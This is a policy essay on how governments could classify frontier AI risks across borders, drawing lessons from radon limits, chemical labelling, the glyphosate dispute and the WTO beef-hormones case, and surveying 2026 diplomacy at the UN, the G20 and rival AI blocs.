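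Even these measures involve some judgement. Scientists combine different gases in one total by converting each into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes over 100 years but about 84 tonnes over 20 years, because methane traps a lot of heat and then breaks down fairly quickly. The methane from a country's cattle therefore counts about three times as much on the shorter timescale. But anyone who knows which timescale a report uses can redo the calculation.

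AI risk has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, since training compute is only a rough guide to danger. Jackson and colleagues describe AI risks as less standardised than risks in other fields, and cite a large catalogue in which many entries overlap. If two governments each reported halving their AI risk, there would be no way to tell whether they meant the same thing.

Much of the data is also private. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, points out that there is very little evidence on something as basic as what people use general-purpose models for. A government would need that information to estimate its exposure, and the companies that run the models are best placed to supply it.

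Morse and colleagues consider industry's information on AI capabilities and risks "unparalleled". They would keep people with current industry ties off the main expert committee, but allow up to three in each working group and set up a separate industry council. These arrangements could bring in useful knowledge, though companies could still choose what to share. An IPCC author who cites unpublished material must make it available to reviewers. If the UN AI panel adopted the same rule, it might have to leave out some of the most important test results.

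Biodiversity is a closer match for AI than climate is in one respect, because no single unit can measure the state of nature. In 2022, governments agreed on 23 global targets, which include conserving 30% of the world's land and 30% of its seas by 2030, and each country sets its own national targets. One country could protect a large area of desert while another protected a small wetland full of rare species, and the total area would not show which had done more for biodiversity. Ecologists can usually visit both places to find out, whereas outsiders usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model.

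## Radiation, chemicals and food: one body of evidence, different limits

Limits on radiation, chemicals and food apply to a single house, drum of solvent or shipment of beef, while climate pledges cover whole countries. The limits therefore show more directly how the same measurement can have different legal results in different countries. In each field, international bodies supply or review much of the evidence, but governments keep the right to set limits. The fields differ in how far a government's limits can depart from its neighbours' and in whether anyone can make it explain why.

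### Radon: a ceiling with room below it

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock and soil and can build up indoors. It decays into solid particles that lodge in the airways and irradiate them. IARC (2025), the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, attributes about 19,000 lung cancer deaths a year in Europe to radon.

Evidence on radiation passes through three international bodies before it reaches national law. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reviews the research. The committee dates from 1955, according to the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2010). The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a private, independent body of specialists, uses these reviews to recommend how to protect people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then writes safety standards, which seven other international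 organisations co-sponsor. Japan's radiation laws take account of both the ICRP's recommendations and the IAEA's standards, according to the country's Ministry of the Environment.

The best European evidence on radon in homes comes from *Radon in homes and risk of lung cancer* (Darby, Hill and colleagues, 2005), which pooled 13 studies from nine countries, covering 7,148 people with lung cancer and 14,208 without it. The risk of lung cancer rose by 8.4% for every 100 becquerels per cubic metre (Bq/m³) of radon measured in the home. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. Radon readings in the same house vary randomly from year to year, which hides part of the effect. After correcting for this, Darby and colleagues estimated a rise of 16% per 100 Bq/m³, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 31%. The data fitted a straight line with no safe level, but did not rule out a threshold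 as high as 150 Bq/m³.

On the corrected estimate, living in a home with a long-term average radon level of 180 Bq/m³ raises the risk of lung cancer by about 29% compared with breathing radon-free air. The chance of lung cancer by age 75 rises from 0.41% to about 0.53% for a lifelong non-smoker and from 10.1% to about 12.8% for a smoker, an increase more than 20 times as large.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends fixing any home with at least 4 picocuries of radon per litre of air, or 148 Bq/m³, so it would advise this owner to act. In the EU, Article 74 of the radiation protection directive requires each member state to set its own reference level, no higher than 300 Bq/m³, and to encourage owners of homes above that level to reduce their radon. A state that chose 100 would therefore encourage this owner to act, but one that chose 300 would have no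 reason to single out this home. Neither the EPA's level nor the directive itself requires homeowners to reduce their radon.

The figure of 300 comes from the ICRP, whose upper level for homes used to be 600. Lecomte, Solomon and colleagues (2014) explain in *Radiological Protection against Radon Exposure* that a review of the epidemiology roughly doubled the estimated risk from a given amount of radon. The ICRP halved the level in response to this evidence, but its tolerance for risk did not change, and it kept its benchmark dose of about 10 millisieverts of radiation a year.

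The ICRP strongly encourages governments to choose a level between 100 and 300 Bq/m³ that is as low as reasonably achievable in their economic and social circumstances. The Bletchley Declaration also refers to "national circumstances", but it gives no numerical range. According to the IAEA's *Radon in buildings*, a government first has to understand how radon exposure varies across its population, how far it can reduce that exposure, and the economic and social consequences of doing so. For workplaces, the IAEA accepts up to 1,000 Bq/m³, because people typically spend about a third as much time there as at home.

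A country may protect more people by getting more homes fixed than by lowering its radon limit. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a level of 100 where possible, but the EPA kept its own, citing the WHO's advice that countries already within the recommended range should first get more people to test and fix their homes. Suppose 100,000 homes exceed a country's limit and 5% of the owners fix them. Lowering the limit might cover another 100,000 homes and, at the same rate, lead to 5,000 more repairs, all in homes with less radon. Raising the repair rate to 20% under the old limit would add 15,000 repairs in the homes that need them most. An AI regulator with a strict legal category and nobody to test models would have the same problem as a country with a strict radon limit and few tests.

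Countries have some discretion even over figures that look like plain measurements. Regulators multiply a radon concentration by a conversion factor to get a dose, and the ICRP has issued new factors. IACRS, a committee of international bodies concerned with radiation safety, leaves national authorities to decide "if and when" to adopt them (IACRS, 2020). Two countries could therefore report different doses for the same radon concentration.

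A government can also change how much risk it accepts while relying on the same science. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to stop requiring nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that the rule relies on a model in which any extra radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to the dose. The Trump administration had called this model flawed, but the commission kept it because no alternative had enough scientific support. The public limit would stay at 100 millirem (1 millisievert) a year above background, but operators would no longer have to reduce doses already under 25 millirem.

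The commission calculated that 100 millirem a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. If risk rises in proportion to dose, 25 millirem a year adds about 9 deaths per 10,000 people, while 3 millirem, the current objective for wastewater from nuclear plants, adds about 1. According to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that it was "just removing the ambiguity". Nieh is right that the maximum doses are not changing, but actual doses near nuclear plants are now well below 25 millirem, and some experts doubt that they would stay there without pressure from the regulator. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reported in late August that the commission was still preparing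 to drop the rule. Because the commission kept the shared model, its critics can calculate how many additional cancer deaths the change might cause.

Governments could adopt a similar ceiling for AI. They might agree, for example, that every country must act by the time a model can break into eight of ten standard test networks, but that any country may act earlier, for instance at four. Such a rule would allow for national circumstances while preventing governments from using them to justify doing nothing.

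### Chemicals: one scale, different cut-offs

The UN's Globally Harmonized System, first published in 2003, sorts chemicals by hazard and gives each category standard wording for labels. United Nations (2017) describes the system's parts as "building blocks" from which a country can assemble its own rules. The system does not harmonise risk assessments, or decisions such as how much of a chemical a worker may breathe.

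Flammable liquids are the simplest example. A liquid's flash point is the lowest temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to ignite near its surface. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, uses all four of the UN system's categories, which cover flash points up to 93 °C. According to REACH Online's *Classification criteria*, the EU uses only the first three, which end at 60 °C.

| Flash point | Category | US workplace rules | EU rules |
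|---|---|---|---|
| Below 23 °C | 1 or 2, depending on boiling point | Flammable | Flammable |
| 23 to 60 °C | 3 | Flammable | Flammable, with an exception for some liquids that do not keep burning |
| Above 60 and up to 93 °C | 4 | Flammable | Not classified as flammable, except for some fuels |

A cleaning solvent with a flash point of 75 °C is therefore a flammable liquid in a factory in Ohio but not in one in Hamburg. The US and the EU agree about the solvent but have set different cutoffs on the same scale. Diesel with the same flash point could be an exception, because the EU allows companies to treat diesel, gas oil and light heating oil as Category 3 up to 75 °C.

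They also rely on the same kind of test, in which a laboratory warms a sample in a small cup and brings a flame near the vapour. The EU's list of accepted methods includes French and German standards, as REACH Online's *Additional Classification Considerations* shows, while OSHA's includes several American ones. But OSHA also accepts any method in the UN system's chapter on flammable liquids, so a manufacturer that picks a method accepted by both needs only one test for both markets.

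The measurement is also useful where the category does not apply. Safety data sheets in the United States and the EU give a liquid's flash point. A factory manager in Hamburg who wants to use the solvent near machinery at 80 °C can see the danger from that figure, even though EU law does not classify the solvent as flammable. A country that decides not to classify an AI model as high-risk could likewise make sure that its hospitals can still see the model's test results.

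Several AI laws already use different cut-offs on the same scale, training compute, although nobody planned this as a common system. Much like the solvent, a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold but below California's. However, compute is a poorer scale than flash point because it is a much less direct measure of the hazard.

A better equivalent would be a common scale of capability levels. At level 1, a model might find known flaws in old software, and at level 4 it might take over a well-defended network without help. One government could impose duties on models at levels 3 and 4, and another only on those at level 4. Both would accept a test result that put a model at level 3.

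### Glyphosate: two disagreements at once

Glyphosate is the main ingredient in Roundup and many other weedkillers. In March 2015 IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans, and the EPA later judged it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

Part of the confusion arises because IARC's categories rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in the top group, although smoking kills far more people. In May 2016 a joint meeting of experts from the WHO and the UN's food agency found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to people through their diet. This is compatible with IARC's finding, because a chemical could cause cancer in farm workers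 who spray it for decades and still do no detectable harm at the doses found in bread.

This difference between hazard and risk does not explain the whole dispute, though people often use it that way. EFSA, the EPA and the European Chemicals Agency also assessed hazard, and they reached a different conclusion from IARC on much the same question. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency, which was deciding on a hazard category under the EU's version of the UN system, found that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

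They disagreed partly because they used different studies. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, while the regulators also relied on unpublished studies from manufacturers. In 2019 Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has been an expert witness in lawsuits over glyphosate, compared the tests for genetic damage that IARC and the EPA had used. He found that the EPA relied mostly on manufacturers' studies, 99% of which found no damage, while IARC relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which found damage. IARC also gave more weight to tests of complete weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while the regulators concentrated on pure glyphosate.

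Assessors with the same study could still analyse it differently. In a 1983 experiment, researchers fed glyphosate to three groups of about 50 male mice, each at a different dose, and left a fourth group unexposed. One unexposed mouse had a kidney tumour, compared with 0, 1 and 3 mice at the low, middle and high doses. A trend test measures whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. Chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong only about 3% of the time. But if only the high-dose and unexposed mice are compared, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 32% of the time.

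IARC treated the trend as evidence of cancer. EFSA gave more weight to comparisons between pairs of groups. It also noted that results were inconsistent across studies and that tumours increased only slightly, at very high doses. Both approaches are defensible. In Heather Douglas's example of the rat livers, experts disagreed at an earlier step, over which growths to count as tumours.

It is dangerous to make a legal category depend automatically on an outside finding, as California's experience shows. In 2017 the state added glyphosate to its list of carcinogens because of IARC's classification, which would have required a cancer warning on many products. Federal courts blocked the warning, largely because most regulators disagreed with IARC. If a government automatically based its high-risk category for AI on the UN panel's findings, it would adopt the panel's standard of proof without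 having decided whether that standard suited its own law.

In June 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the EPA's assessment of glyphosate's effects on human health, partly because the agency had not followed its own cancer guidelines. The agency did not change its scientific view, but it had to justify it again.

The EU has dealt with one cause of the dispute. Since March 2021, companies seeking approval for a pesticide have had to notify EFSA of the studies they commission, and EFSA publishes the studies they submit, apart from confidential details. This makes it hard for a company to run five studies and submit only the two with the best results. AI developers could register their safety tests in the same way before running them. Outsiders have no list of the tests a developer ran, so they cannot tell whether it left out one with bad results.

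### Hormones in beef: a duty to assess the risk

The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes furthest in making governments justify their limits. Its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), in effect since 1995, covers measures that affect trade and protect people, animals or plants from dangers such as contaminated food, pests and disease.

Each member can choose its own level of protection, including zero risk. Rules that conform to international standards, such as those of the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food, are presumed lawful under the agreement. A government that wants stricter rules has to base them on a risk assessment. It must also avoid restricting trade more than necessary, and must not treat comparable risks in arbitrarily different ways if this discriminates against other countries or disguises protectionism. If a measure restricts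 another member's exports and does not follow an international standard, Article 5.8 requires the government to give that member its reasons on request.

The leading case, EC–Hormones, concerned a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada, where farmers used six such hormones, challenged the ban in 1996. Codex had adopted standards for five of the six the year before. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the ban violated the agreement because the European Community had not based it on a risk assessment.

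The Community was free to aim for zero risk from hormones in beef, but it had not assessed the risk of people getting cancer from residues in meat from treated cattle. Its studies were evidence of a hazard and dealt only with whether the hormones could cause cancer in general. One expert estimated that up to one in a million women might develop breast cancer from eating such meat, but the judges gave this little weight because the expert had not studied that question specifically.

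The ruling still left governments considerable freedom. The Appellate Body required only a "rational relationship" between a measure and the risk assessment. The assessment does not have to quantify the risk, and a government can rely on qualified scientists who hold a minority view. It can also consider how people behave in practice, such as whether farmers inject too much of a hormone or inject it in the wrong place. In an AI case, a government could consider careless users and weak passwords as well as results from a well-run laboratory.

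The European Community also defended the ban by citing the precautionary principle, the idea that governments can act before they have proof of harm. The Appellate Body replied that the principle did not override the duty to assess risk, and that Article 5.7 already reflected the principle. That article allows provisional measures when there is too little scientific evidence for a proper assessment, but the government must use the available information, seek what it needs for a more objective assessment, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

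The Community had not relied on Article 5.7 in the original case. After losing, it kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate with extra tariffs on $116.8 million of trade a year and Canada on C$11.3 million. In 2003 the EU made the ban permanent for one hormone, oestradiol, and provisional for the other five. A second round of litigation ended in 2008 without a decision on whether the new ban was lawful. The sides later settled, with the EU giving hormone-free beef more access to its market. The WTO was able to make Europe explain its policy and face retaliatory tariffs, but the ban remains in force.

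Article 5.7 would suit the evidence dilemma in AI well. Suppose early tests suggest that a new model can help amateurs make a pathogen, but the tests are small and their results conflict. A government could restrict the model for six months, commission a larger study, and then decide whether to keep the restriction. The United States did not publish the finding that ended its June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models, so a country that wanted to follow its example would not know when to lift its own restriction.

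The SPS Agreement also has a serious limitation as a template for AI rules. Exporters' governments can use it to challenge another country's rules as too strict, but it gives no similar help to a country harmed by its neighbour's weak rules. Weak rules are the greater worry with an AI model that anyone can use from abroad. Enforcement has also weakened, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 and a losing government can often stall a case by appealing.

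### What AI has and lacks

The table compares the four examples with frontier AI.

| | Who measures or assesses | Who draws the line | Who can demand reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon in homes | UNSCEAR reviews the science; national surveys and householders measure radon | Governments, with an international ceiling of 300 Bq/m³ that is binding in the EU | The European Commission, from EU members |
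| Flammable liquids | Manufacturers, using standard tests | The UN system defines the categories; governments choose which to use | Domestic courts, depending on national law |
| Glyphosate and cancer | IARC assesses the hazard; regulators assess hazard and risk | Governments | Domestic courts, in some countries |
| Hormones in beef | Governments, often using international expert assessments | Governments | WTO members whose exports are affected |
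| Frontier AI | The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* review the science; developers and national institutes test models | Governments, with no common ceiling or scale | Domestic courts, depending on national law |

AI already has an equivalent of UNSCEAR in the UN panel and the safety report, which review evidence without setting limits. The joint tests by national institutes are the beginnings of a common laboratory.

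AI has no equivalent of the ICRP, so after the scientists report, nobody is responsible for proposing a specific limit, explaining the reasoning and revising the limit when the evidence changes. The Seoul ministers hoped to identify thresholds for severe risk, and Raman and colleagues described how to construct them but gave no numbers. The Group of 77's request for recommendations from the UN panel shows demand for a body that makes them, and Bengio was right that the panel would become politicised if it met the request. A separate group could recommend limits without compromising the panel, just as UNSCEAR can concentrate on the science because the ICRP makes the recommendations. The group could be private, like the ICRP, and so would not need a treaty or a UN vote, but it would need specialists whom many governments trust and funding that does not come from AI companies.

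Such a group would have a harder job than the ICRP, which can express most of its advice in a few units that instruments measure directly. The properties of radon and solvents also stay the same from year to year, while an AI model given new tools may be able to do things next month that it failed to do in today's test. Recommended limits for AI would therefore need frequent review, and a test result would need a date and a description of the tools the model had, much as a flash point is of little use without the name of the test method.

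Governments also have no general international duty to give reasons for the category they assign to an AI risk, and no rule like Article 5.7 makes them look for better evidence while a temporary restriction is in force. They could adopt the evidence rule without a court to enforce it. Each emergency restriction on a model would come with a review date, a list of the tests still needed and the name of the agency that has to run them.

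## When one country's classification exposes others

A government can weigh the evidence honestly, publish its reasons and still choose a category that hurts people in other countries. This is seldom a problem with a hiring tool, because most applicants live where the employer uses it. But if a model helps criminals break into hospital computer systems, most of the victims may be abroad.

### Why a lenient category can make sense at home

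Suppose a company in country F has developed a powerful model. Safety controls would cost F $5 billion a year in delayed products and lost sales, but would prevent $2 billion of harm in F and $8 billion in the rest of the world. These figures are invented.

If F's government counts only harm to its own residents, it puts the model in a low-risk category because the controls would leave F $3 billion worse off. If it counted harm to everyone, the controls would cost $5 billion and bring $10 billion of benefits, a net gain of $5 billion. F has not misread the evidence, and a better estimate of the harm abroad would not change its decision because it does not count that harm.

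Other countries could pay F to adopt the controls. Any payment between $3 billion and $8 billion would leave both sides better off. At $4 billion, F would gain $1 billion and the others $4 billion. But each country would prefer the others to pay, and F would have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

International law has sometimes put the cost on the country where the harm starts. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal held that a state may not allow fumes from its territory to cause serious injury in another state. By analogy, F would have to pay for its own controls. However, the tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of the injury, and a cyberattack is much harder to trace to a particular foreign model than fumes are to a smelter.

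The problem is worse when several countries are in F's position. Suppose five countries each have their own developer, and each country's controls cost it $5 billion and prevent $2 billion of harm at home and $2 billion in each of the other four. If all five adopt controls, each avoids $10 billion of harm and comes out $5 billion ahead. But whatever the others do, each can save a net $3 billion by dropping its own controls. All five could therefore end up without controls, although each would prefer a common rule.

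### Models that nobody can recall

A country's controls can do some good by themselves, but they often do little when a developer elsewhere openly releases a similar model by publishing its weights for anyone to download. If five developers in different countries have equally dangerous models, and four keep theirs on their own servers while the fifth releases its model openly, criminals can download that one. The four cautious countries will have paid for controls that prevent very little.

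What governments need from each other depends on how much harm each faces at home. Suppose each of the five countries would suffer $10 billion of harm if one of the models were openly released. A government that trusts the other four to act has good reason to spend $5 billion on controls, because it avoids $10 billion of harm at home. If it doubts one of them, it may expect the money to be wasted. These governments need proof of each other's controls more than they need payments. But if one of the five is like F, with only $2 billion at stake at home, it will refuse to spend the $5 billion even with that proof, and the other four countries' controls won't prevent the harm.

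When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could disable them for every customer because it controlled access to them. If it had published the weights, it could not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded. A developer can withhold the next version and ask websites to remove the files, but people with copies can keep using them and train the model to ignore its safeguards.

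Open release has benefits abroad too. A hospital in Nairobi could run an open model on its own computers, adapt it to Kiswahili and keep patients' records in the building. Participants in the July 2026 policy dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought China had helped other countries build their abilities more through open models than through diplomatic commitments.

F should count these benefits as well as the harm. If its controls also deprived foreign users of $6 billion of benefits, they would cost $11 billion in total and prevent $10 billion of harm, so F would be right to reject them. The case for restricting open release is therefore strong for a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen and weak for most others.

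Developers can reduce the danger by releasing a model in stages. They can first offer it through their own servers, see how people misuse it, and publish the weights some months later if the problems are manageable. Participants in the dialogue saw Chinese developers moving towards staged releases, though under commercial pressure.

### Developers that could move

Leniency in one country can also weaken the rules in others. If the developer in a strict country moves to F, the strict country loses jobs and tax revenue but is still exposed to the model. Its government may relax its rules before the developer leaves.

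There is little evidence of developers relocating to avoid stricter rules. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) warns of "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, but gives no example of a developer that relocated. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters unless it also gave up its European customers. Frontier developers also need large data centres and scarce researchers, which are hard to move.

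A company that gives its model away and has no staff or sales in Europe has much less to fear from European fines. Governments may also weaken their rules to keep companies that never meant to leave. For both reasons, governments would be unwise to wait for a famous relocation before agreeing on common rules.

### The case for common categories

One response would be for every country to use the same categories. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, wants governments to coordinate their risk classifications, recognise each other's and gradually build one internationally accepted system. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work.

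The best argument for common categories is the "barrel effect". A barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave, and a gap in one country's rules can likewise become a global risk. This describes openly released models well. Common categories would also let companies classify a product once and make countries' incident figures easier to compare.

The World Internet Conference cites the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) as relevant experience, but does not design an equivalent for AI. INES has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents at level 7. The scale rates events but does not determine which reactors a country may license. Two countries can agree that an accident was a level 5 and still have very different nuclear laws. INES is therefore a better precedent for describing AI accidents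 in common terms than for giving AI systems the same legal category in every country.

A common scale for accidents would be useful now. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, but the White House did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). With a scale, the two governments could agree, for example, to report every event at level 4 or above within 24 hours. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) discusses such triggers and thresholds, as well as the disagreement over whether near misses count.

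Governments would also need a way to correct ratings. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident level 4 and took a month to raise the rating to level 7. A government embarrassed by an AI accident might be just as slow, so other affected governments should be able to challenge its rating.

Common legal categories for everyday uses are harder to justify. A country with many vulnerable hospitals has good reason to be stricter about hospital software than one with few, so a single list would be wrong for at least one of them. It is also unclear who would write the list. According to a UN count cited by the World Internet Conference, only seven of the 193 member states took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years, and 118 took part in none.

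It proposes to address this inequality by matching each country's responsibilities to its level of development and technical capacity, with leading developers responsible for assessing frontier models. This is fair, but it means accepting much of the case against common categories. If the same label carries different duties in Laos and the United States, the two countries are using one term for different legal categories.

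### The case for full national discretion

The United States is the most prominent defender of letting each country make these decisions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

There are good arguments for this position. Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not an international committee. Countries can also learn from each other's experiments. The UN panel found little evidence on which governance instruments work, so a common rule adopted today could be a mistake that every country makes at once, and no country would have a different rule to compare it with.

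Countries also have different needs. Tanner and colleagues report that before the UN's Global Dialogue in July, governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A country with few doctors might reasonably accept a diagnostic tool with an error rate that would be too high for a country with many.

All these arguments are much weaker when the harm crosses a border. Kenyans cannot vote out officials in Washington or Beijing. If a lenient country experiments with a model that can help make a pathogen, the experiment includes people in other countries who never agreed to take part. Countries can learn from each other's experiments only if they record the results in comparable ways, which requires some international agreement.

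The US government has not consistently followed this principle. In June it restricted Anthropic's models in an attempt to control who could use them around the world. In September it hosted a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, where it pressed the other members to avoid new AI rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official had said the US would also urge members not to create new oversight bodies.

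Under full national discretion, Brazil could create as many oversight bodies as it wanted. Kratsios instead promoted a set of "Carolina Principles" for other countries to adopt. TVBS's *G20科技會議 美敦促各國少干預AI規範*, which draws on Reuters, noted that the American aim broadly matched what the largest AI companies, nearly all of them American, wanted. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI policy even while it was divided at home. The American position is closer to a common standard of light regulation than to leaving the choice to each country.

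### A common minimum, with reasons

A third option is to let governments keep their own categories above a common minimum and make them explain their choices when another country asks. The minimum would cover only dangers that a country cannot keep out by itself. Each government would still decide how to classify everything else, including hiring tools.

World trade rules on food already let exporting countries' governments ask other governments to explain their rules, and a country harmed by its neighbour's lenient AI rules needs the same right. It could ask F to publish its estimate of the harm at home and abroad, the evidence for that estimate, and the finding that would change its classification. F would then have to state that it was avoiding $5 billion of costs while exposing others to $8 billion of harm. This might not embarrass F, but the other countries would know what was at stake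 and could offer to share the cost or restrict F's products.

A narrow minimum is also easier to negotiate. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that a narrower focus on security risks may be more practical and could still avoid a dangerous race to the bottom. Governments that disagree about privacy or unemployment may still agree that nobody should publish instructions for making a pandemic virus.

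Critics could reply that a minimum tends to become a maximum, because a government that meets it has an excuse to do no more. That danger is one reason to apply the duty to explain above the minimum as well. Cheating is a harder problem. If F falsely claims to have tested a model, honest countries pay for controls that do not protect them. Independent testers would therefore need access to the models, which they often lack now.

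The minimum would also achieve little without the United States and China, which have most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Because of the same concentration, other countries would have to do little. Panama and Laos, which have no frontier developers to regulate, would mainly report incidents and help investigate them.

### What governments are doing

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging in four areas, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

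- AI has great promise for development, but countries need the capacity to use and shape it as well as access to it.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills affect who benefits.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of AI development and use.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need more cooperation and interoperable approaches.

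None of these is a common minimum for frontier models. The fourth allows for one, since the co-chairs also want to identify "areas of possible convergence", but it contains no commitments.

The EU came closer to addressing the cross-border problem. According to Tanner and colleagues, its representative, Roberto Viola, called for an independent scientific baseline that governments could trust and cautioned them against competing to have the weakest rules. A baseline would help governments agree on how dangerous a model is, but it would not persuade F to adopt controls, because F already accepts the evidence.

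The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third session. Chan and Alden, of the foreign policy think tank LSE IDEAS, warn that the new UN mechanisms could lack substance. Two days of discussion a year will not produce detailed rules, but the Dialogue is the only one of these forums where every UN member can object to such rules.

Britain has made the proposal closest to a common minimum. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

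- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third could become international rules fairly easily, but the first is a goal that nobody knows how to guarantee. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently follows its developers' intentions. A useful compact would therefore have to specify what a developer must do when it cannot show that a model is under control, such as keeping it off the internet or stopping its training. The institute is due to publish proposed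 international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

Britain is in an awkward position because it is asking other countries to accept duties that it has not yet imposed at home. It will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address. A short British law on incident reporting and independent testing would make the proposal more convincing and need not wait for the G20.

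*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 to lead on global guardrails, but needs the support of the United States and China. Their recent behaviour offers some hope. At the Washington summit in September, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, which is very close to the compact's central principle (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Xi and Donald Trump agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions made with AI, although neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

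But between those two meetings, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Britain would do best to start with incident reporting, because Washington and Beijing have already agreed to a channel for it and neither would need to change how it classifies models.

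The G20's record gives only weak grounds for optimism. Turobov (2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of racing or rivalry in their discussions of AI governance. But all the members negotiate these texts, so such language would be unlikely to appear even if the talks were tense.

If the United States and China hold back, others could still act together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate, and recommends that Britain help them. Britain, Japan, Brazil and the EU could require the same safety tests for any frontier model sold in their markets, and most American and Chinese companies would want to keep those customers. Shared tests would not stop a developer with no sales there from publishing a dangerous model, so middle powers cannot replace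 the two largest ones.

China and the United States are meanwhile building separate groups. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The organisation aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, in a speech covered by Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Participants in the dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and some thought the organisation offered more optics than clear commitments.

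The US-led Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is mainly about securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and Argentina, joined in June, bringing the total to 24 signatories. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a critical article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the United States and nine other participants signed a declaration in November on closer coordination over sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Several participants in the July dialogue questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public framework or roadmap.

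Neither group's stated aims include common risk categories, so they are not currently rival systems of classification, though they could become so. Chan and Alden warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards, which would also make test results harder to compare. Countries can join both groups, as Kazakhstan has. Countries that belong to both would gain the most from a single set of tests.

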